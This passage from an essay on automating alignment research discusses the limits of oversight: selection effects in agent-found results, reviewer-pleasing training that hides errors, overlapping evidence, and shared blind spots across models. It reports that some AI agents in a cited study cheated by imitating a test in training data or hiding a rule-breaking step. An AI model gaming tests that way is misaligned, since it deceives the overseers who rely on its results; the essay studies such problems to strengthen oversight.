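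Chen, Wen and Kirchner acknowledge that the comparison was uneven. The human researchers couldn't revise their ideas after seeing results, and the agents' figure was the best of about 150 attempts. If 150 equally good methods had random errors in their scores, the top score would be about 2.6 standard deviations too high. Chen, Wen and Kirchner therefore suggest that people choose or build the tests, agents search for promising methods, and people refine them.

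Much of the philosophy and economics is needed for choosing the tests, because someone has to decide what counts as deception and whether the tests cover the cases that matter. When the agents worked towards only one test, their improvements didn't carry over to others. Some agents also cheated, for example by building training data that imitated a test or by hiding a step that broke the rules. The researchers detected cheating in 2.4% of 1,601 runs and excluded those runs, but they may have missed other cases.

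### Relying on a model to judge alignment

An economist who asks a model whether trained networks satisfy the conditions of her theorem will get a fluent answer whether or not it's correct. She can't easily check it because she doesn't know the field. If she asked a human expert, she could at least rely on the expert's reputation and colleagues. To rely on a model, she needs to know that it is honest and competent on questions she can't judge, which is close to the alignment problem she is trying to solve.

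Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues (2026), in *Automated alignment is harder than you think*, argue that automating alignment research could end in disaster even if no model deliberately sabotages the work. They are concerned about tasks that have no clear standard of success and on which human judgement is systematically wrong. An important example is deciding what tests on today's models reveal about a system too dangerous to test in the same way. In science, later work exposes most such mistakes, but in alignment people might release a dangerous system before that happens.

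Training a model to satisfy human reviewers can make its work look more reliable than it is. Suppose a model's research contains 100 errors, and reviewers can spot 80 of them. Training on their feedback removes 72 of those 80 and none of the other 20. The reviewers now find 8 errors instead of 80 and conclude that the work is ten times better, but they still miss the same 20.

Combining evidence is another weak point. Suppose someone thinks a system is as likely to be safe as not, and five studies each produce a result that is three times as likely if the system is safe as if it is not. If the studies are independent, the odds that it is safe rise to 3^5, or 243 to 1 (99.6%). If all five rest on the same assumption and so amount to one study, the odds are only 3 to 1 (75%). Bowkis and colleagues expect AI-generated research to overlap more than human research does, because copies of a model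 share the same training. The overall conclusion could therefore be badly overconfident even if every study is correct within its scope.

Different models may also make the same errors, which limits the benefit of asking several of them. Suppose each of three models misses a mistake 20% of the time. If their misses are independent, all three miss it 0.8% of the time. If half of each model's misses come from a blind spot they all share, all three miss it about 10% of the time, and adding more models with the same blind spot can't bring that rate below 10%. Adding a human specialist who also misses 20% of mistakes, but independently of the models, would reduce it to about 2%. Models from different companies may share fewer blind spots than copies of one model, though they have learned from much of the same text.

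Specialists are particularly useful where the written record is wrong or incomplete. James Watson copied the shapes of the DNA bases from a chemistry textbook, and Jerry Donohue knew they were wrong. A model trained on the chemistry textbooks of 1952 would probably have repeated the error. A model also could not have learned from the text of Joe Weber's 1996 paper that his colleagues no longer trusted him.

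But specialists don't have time to read everything. IT之家 reports that Anthropic's monitoring system flags about 100,000 records of AI agents' work for further checks each week, and that only about 50 of them go to people. If 1% of a model's claims are wrong and a specialist can recognise the errors, checking 300 claims at random gives a 95% chance of finding at least one error. Random checks can therefore show that a model is unreliable, but they could easily miss a single false claim on which a whole design depends.

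People can also ask models for work that is easier to check. A proof that a computer can verify is as trustworthy from a dishonest model as from an honest one, although people still have to judge whether it proves the right statement. For questions that can't be put in this form, Bowkis and colleagues consider two approaches the leading candidates. One is scalable oversight, such as debate between models, which tries to break a hard judgement into parts that people can assess. Bowkis and colleagues doubt that existing versions can deal with overlapping evidence. The other is to train models on tasks that people can check and hope that good performance carries over to the rest. Todd expects a good deal of it to carry over, but nobody can directly measure whether it has done so on the tasks that matter most.

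A mixed team has an advantage over one person working with an AI model. Each member can question the model about her own field, where she can recognise a bad answer, and tell the others how far to trust it on that subject. An economist working alone can test the model thoroughly only on economics, and would have to guess whether it is equally reliable on philosophy.
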